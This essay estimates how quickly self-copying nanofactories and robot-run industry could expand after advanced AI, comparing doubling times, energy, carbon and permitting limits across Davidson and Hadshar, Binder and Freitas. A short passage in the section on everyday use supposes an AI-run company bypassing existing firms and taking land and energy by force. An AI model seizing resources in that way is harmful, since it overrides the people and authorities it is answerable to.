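Suppose that someone has a working nanofactory that weighs one kilogram and wants a billion tonnes of such machinery, a little more than half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year. Getting there takes 40 doublings, because 2^40 is about a trillion. The time needed depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes:

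| Doubling time | Example | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Drexler's factory | 40 hours |
| 15 hours | Phoenix's tabletop factory | 25 days |
| 3 days | Fruit flies, roughly | 4 months |
| 6 weeks | Rats in good conditions | 4.6 years |
| 1 year | NASA's lunar factory | 40 years |
| 6 years | The world's robots, most recently | 240 years |

Starting mass matters less than doubling time, but ordinary industry has a large head start. The world's industrial robots probably weigh more than a million tonnes together, and growing from a million tonnes to a billion takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. A one-kilogram nanofactory would need about forty doublings to reach a billion tonnes. If it doubled every three days, it could start more than nine years after the robots and reach that mass at the same time. If it doubled every three months, it would need ten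 years, the same as the robots.

### Robots first, nanotechnology last

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that factories would multiply quickly once AI can do most intellectual work. They work at Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, and call their paper a rough research note. They expect growth in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and advising each one. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office staff moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by 12, which they round to about ten.

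That is probably too high. Damon Binder, in the third part of his 2026 series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap, a gain of roughly 17 percent. The rest comes from things like location and pricing, which other plants can't copy by following good advice.

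In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the doubling time uses data on American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the paper). At that rate, they could make the equivalent of their own capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

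The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because someone also has to build new factories, then shorten it because AI would replace the paid office work. They settle on about one year, although one line in their appendix gives "a few years".

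A robot can pay for itself long before it could build another robot. The payback time also depends on today's wages, which millions of robots would push down. If the price of manual labour fell to a tenth of its current level, the payback time would rise from five months to more than four years. The estimate based on factory output is therefore better, and Davidson and Hadshar also give it more weight.

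Nanotechnology is the third stage. Smaller machines work faster, so engineers would keep shrinking them. Davidson and Hadshar cite *Nanosystems* for the details. They base their estimate of the final growth rate on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that takes less than ten minutes.

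Flies and rats are poor models for a complete industry because they eat food that other organisms have made. Duckweed is a better model because it lives on sunlight, water and minerals. But Binder points out in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that even the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity, hold a large stable structure or move energy over long distances.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time itself to shrink as manufacturers learn from experience. From the history of other industries, they guess that it would halve after every one to five doublings. If the first doubling takes a time T and the doubling time halves after every n doublings, even an endless series of doublings takes only

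T / (1 − 2^(−1/n))

If T is one year, this comes to two years when n is 1, just under five when n is 3, and nearly eight when n is 5. Learning could therefore matter more than the length of the first doubling.

Doubling can't continue forever. In Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation, robots would be doubling in less than a second by the time the Earth ran out of energy for them, which is a good reason not to extend a learning curve that far. Hardly any industry except chip-making has followed a learning curve through the 30 doublings that the calculation requires. They instead use doubling times of days or weeks, taken from biology, as their limit.

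They mention that AI might develop nanotechnology early and skip the robot stage, but they don't argue for this possibility. In their main sequence, nanotechnology comes after years of growth with larger machines. Although they expect explosive growth, this path is much slower than Yudkowsky's week.

### What American industry could do without workers

Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a more detailed estimate from government records of what each industry buys from the others. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he divides the US economy into 398 industries, accounts for the equipment each one needs, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also described self-copying machines.

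With only one industry, the calculation would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the amount of equipment needed per dollar of annual output. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.65, the growth rate g is 0.62 a year, and the industry doubles in 1.1 years. Binder's actual calculation gives almost the same result for current operations when labour is free.

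He then adds costs and delays one after another. The table gives the doubling times in years for plants that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and for plants that never stop:

| What the model includes | Normal stops | No stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
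| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption by people | 2.2 | 1.2 |

These figures assume today's production methods. In the third part, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and lets each industry choose older methods that use more labour and less equipment. An owner with plenty of cheap robots, for example, would do well to choose a 1947 steel mill. With these changes, his estimate is four to eight months.

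Those are maximum rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output today and would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Binder therefore expects, in a separate article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), that total production will take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

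Binder's one-year figure is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but it isn't independent confirmation. They thank him for suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital, and both calculations use US government accounts.

Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvests half of its output would double in 20 months. China's economy took about seven years to double in its best decade, even though the country invested more than 40 percent of its output for most of the 2000s and 2010s and had hundreds of millions of rural workers who could move into factories. Much of China's investment went into housing and roads, which its new workers needed, and this could explain part of the gap. Still, a gap this large suggests that real economies lose a lot of time in ways that the tables don't record.

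A reader who reposted an interview by Moorhouse (2026) on an online forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal little about how likely it is. The objection is fair. Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, so his numbers can't help predict whether full automation will come.

### The last tasks that people do

Most economists start with a model in which people are scarce. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, describes the usual version, in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas. Doubling the machines and the workers doubles output and supports more research, and any number of people can use a new idea at once. Growth could therefore accelerate if investment could double the number of workers, but it can't.

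*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how growth is limited when production requires both machines and workers. A second excavator adds little if there is only one driver, so long-run growth has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Once machines can do every essential task, the economy can grow by making more computers and robots.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy moves from one condition to the other by itself. Machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate, and output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that the infinite output in such models is impossible in reality. The result means that growth would keep accelerating until it met a limit that the model leaves out.

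The strongest objection from growth theory concerns whatever tasks remain. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, and people still have to do a share h of the work. If all workers move to those tasks, output can grow to

1 / h

times its present level before it runs out of people. One task in 20 allows 20-fold growth, or a little over four doublings, and one in 1,000 allows about ten. Human work limits growth here in the same way that imported parts limit a lunar factory.

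Binder replies that by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, someone will probably have automated the last tasks. That is plausible for tasks that are merely difficult, but less convincing for tasks that the law reserves for people, such as approving a new plant. Even so, a young nanofactory industry would be far below this ceiling. If every tonne of machinery required one hour of human inspection a year, a billion tonnes would need about 500,000 full-time inspectors.

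*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the same idea to physical work, which may be harder for AI than office work. In its numerical example, workers' share of income settles at about half once AI has taken over cognitive tasks, and reaches zero by year 100, after machines have also taken over physical tasks. The order is plausible, but the dates deserve almost no weight because the example assumes that all the world's AI starts with a combined capacity of 10^22 computing operations a year. One of the eight-chip servers in Binder's model could perform that many in four days.

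Expansion also needs outside funding until its own earnings can cover it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which the savings from machines and AI cover the investment needed to keep automating. Reaching that point depends on income and saving as well as technology, so a nanofactory could work perfectly and still need outside investors for years. Those investors might be easy to find, because a machine that doubles every few days quickly earns back almost any price if people want its products.

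### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from developing products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind what the technology can do. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan adds that testing an AI model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

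Electric motors are the standard example. Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920. Factories had been built around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with one large motor, and much more by putting up new buildings with a motor on each machine.

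*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Binder adds that AI systems that can do whole jobs would spread more like skilled workers arriving in a country than like a new kind of engine. He also thinks a few years of delay matter little when experts disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive. That is reasonable for the long run, but a forecast of the first years after superintelligence has to get this delay right.

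A superintelligence might also bypass existing firms. Electrifying factories took decades, partly because thousands of owners had to decide to rebuild. An AI with its own factories would not have to persuade other owners, since it could undersell them or trade with other AI-run companies. It would still need land, energy and permission to build, unless it could take the land and energy by force.

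The people who expect rapid growth can point to the Second World War. The United States made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, when car companies were building planes as well. This was one of the fastest expansions of heavy manufacturing ever:

| What grew | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft production | 1940–44 | 1 |
| Solar panels, smartphones, electric cars | Their fastest growth | About 2 |
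| Chinese steel production | 2000–05 | 3.5 |
| The whole US economy | 1939–44 | About 5 |
| The world's industrial robots | Most recent doubling | 6 |
| The whole Chinese economy | 2000–10 | 7 |

Aircraft production doubled four times in four years under a government that bought everything and could override most objections. But it grew that fast because it drew workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which took about five years to nearly double. Ford started clearing the site for its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, and the plant didn't reach about one bomber an hour until 1944.

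The wartime figures don't set an upper limit on speed, because a superintelligence would presumably plan better than Ford and robots don't need training. But the figures suggest that yearly doubling is about the best people have managed with large machines, and only for one kind of product at a time.

### A wait for every copy, or a wait only once

Regulation, testing and siting can slow growth differently depending on whether every new factory has to wait or only the first. A government that takes two years to approve a design adds two years to the total time, but having to wait for a separate permit or power line for every factory slows all later growth.

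Binder gives the formula for repeated delays. If a factory system would grow at a rate r without any wait, and new capacity takes a time τ to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × exp(−gτ)

The table applies this to a nanofactory that would otherwise double every three days:

| Wait for each new factory | Doubling time | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 4 months |
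| 1 week | 6 days | 8 months |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.5 years |
| 6 months | 6.5 weeks | 5 years |
| 2 years | 4.4 months | 15 years |

With a six-month wait, even a factory that copied itself in an hour would need a little over two years. This is a serious problem for forecasts that just multiply a design's copying time by 40.

The owner can avoid some of the waiting at first. A thousand kilograms of nanofactories would fit in a shed, so the first ten doublings might need no new site. The delays would matter later, when the machines need power stations, mines and large areas of land.

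Construction times depend heavily on where the factory is. Tesla's contractors built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, while its plant near Berlin opened more than two years after the company announced it. Binder expects robot crews to finish such buildings in three to six months. He also argues that countries with strict rules couldn't stop the expansion for long, because a permissive country would become far richer and "someone would say yes". That may be true, but a permissive country would also need energy, raw materials and protection from its neighbours.

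It is harder to avoid testing by moving. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. This was extremely fast for a vaccine, and tests and production took almost all of that time. A nanofactory that made simple building blocks would need less testing than a vaccine, while one that could make weapons would probably face much longer delays.

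### The economics of a household nanofactory

In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) imagined a ten-kilogram machine that makes one kilogram of products an hour and sells for $4,400. He assumed the machine would take 20 years to reach almost every household in a developed country. If it could copy itself at that hourly rate, the number of machines could double every ten hours. Starting from one machine, 27 doublings would produce enough for the roughly 130 million American households in just over 11 days.

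Making the machines therefore takes up very little of the 20 years. Freitas expected manufacturers to block customers from making more nanofactories, because a company that makes a machine for $10 and sells it for $4,400 has a strong reason to prevent free copies. He also expected governments to license and inspect the machines and restrict what they could make.

This is a good argument about consumers, but the manufacturer could still copy the machines. A company or an AI that owned them and wanted more could let them double freely in its own plants, so its industry might grow very quickly even though households would get nanofactories slowly.

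Freitas estimated that products would still cost at least 30 cents a kilogram, including 10 cents for the machine and 20 cents for taxes, licences and similar charges. Most goods would then be very cheap, but people would not be much richer. Manufacturing accounts for about a tenth of the US economy, so if it became free and nothing else changed, the country could afford only about 11 percent more of everything. Larger gains would have to come from new products or using the cheap machines to automate other work.

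Robin Hanson, the economist who guessed that something like APM was one to three centuries away, has also modeled how fast an economy could grow once machines replace workers. Binder cites this 2001 model among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year. Anyone who accepts both the guess and the model would expect ordinary robots to bring rapid growth long before nanofactories exist.

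### Shortages now, and what a nanofactory would still need

Electricity is already a limit for companies building AI. World electricity demand is growing by a little under 4 percent a year, which would double it in about 20 years, and US power plants have recently waited around five years for a connection to the grid. Binder's four years would be much faster, and he gets it only by assuming that investors can buy up most of the machinery and construction work they need.

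Chips are scarce too. The clearest case in 2026 is memory, because AI data centres buy so much of it. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called memory a good indicator of what a rush to expand looks like. Another expected advanced chips to limit the growth of the whole economy. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, and that building more plants at once could make up for long construction times. He admitted that he hadn't studied chips separately, and a new chip plant takes years to build and tune, so this is probably the weakest part of his estimate.

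Robot makers would also have to expand enormously. Factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made as of 2025, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of human-level AI. That is possible if carmakers convert their plants, because humanoid robots and cars use similar parts.

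A nanofactory would make its own processors, motors and arms, so shortages of chips and robots would matter only until the first one worked. It would still need carbon, and a billion tonnes of diamondoid contains about as much as five months of the world's natural gas production. Even with all the world's gas output, the factory could keep doubling every three days only until it reached about 26 million tonnes, and it would then need another five or six months to reach a billion. With 1 percent of the gas, reaching a billion tonnes would take about 46 years, unless the factory also built equipment to mine coal or extract carbon from the air.

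Energy sets a similar limit. Binder shows that an economy's sustained growth rate is limited by how quickly its power supply can generate the energy used to build it. He designs a light, short-lived solar power system that could double in about ten days to a month, though he leaves out atomically precise manufacturing. If a nanofactory needs 100 million joules to make each kilogram, the figure Freitas assumed for runaway replicators, the last doubling, from half a billion to a billion tonnes, would take about 190 terawatts for three days, compared with the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. If the same doubling took a year, 1.6 terawatts would be enough.

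The factory could make its own solar collectors, but they would have to be very light. Under the same assumptions, a square metre of collector captures enough energy to make about 35 grams of new machinery a day. For the factory to double in three days, it and its collectors could together weigh only about 150 grams per square metre of collector, roughly twice as much as office paper. A billion tonnes of factory would then need nearly 7 million square kilometres of collectors, enough to cover most of Australia.

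A limit on the economy's total size doesn't prevent fast growth below that limit, so *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) goes too far in arguing that limits on energy and waste rule out explosive growth altogether. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, which leaves room for 10 to 13 doublings.

Freitas set a much lower limit for machines that run all the time. He calculated that the planet could tolerate the heat from about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person, or 80 million tonnes for 8 billion people. A nanofactory that started at one kilogram would reach that total after about 36 doublings. Its owner could keep making buildings, solar panels and other things that produce little heat, but would have to run most additional machines only part of the time, make them more efficient or move them into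 space.
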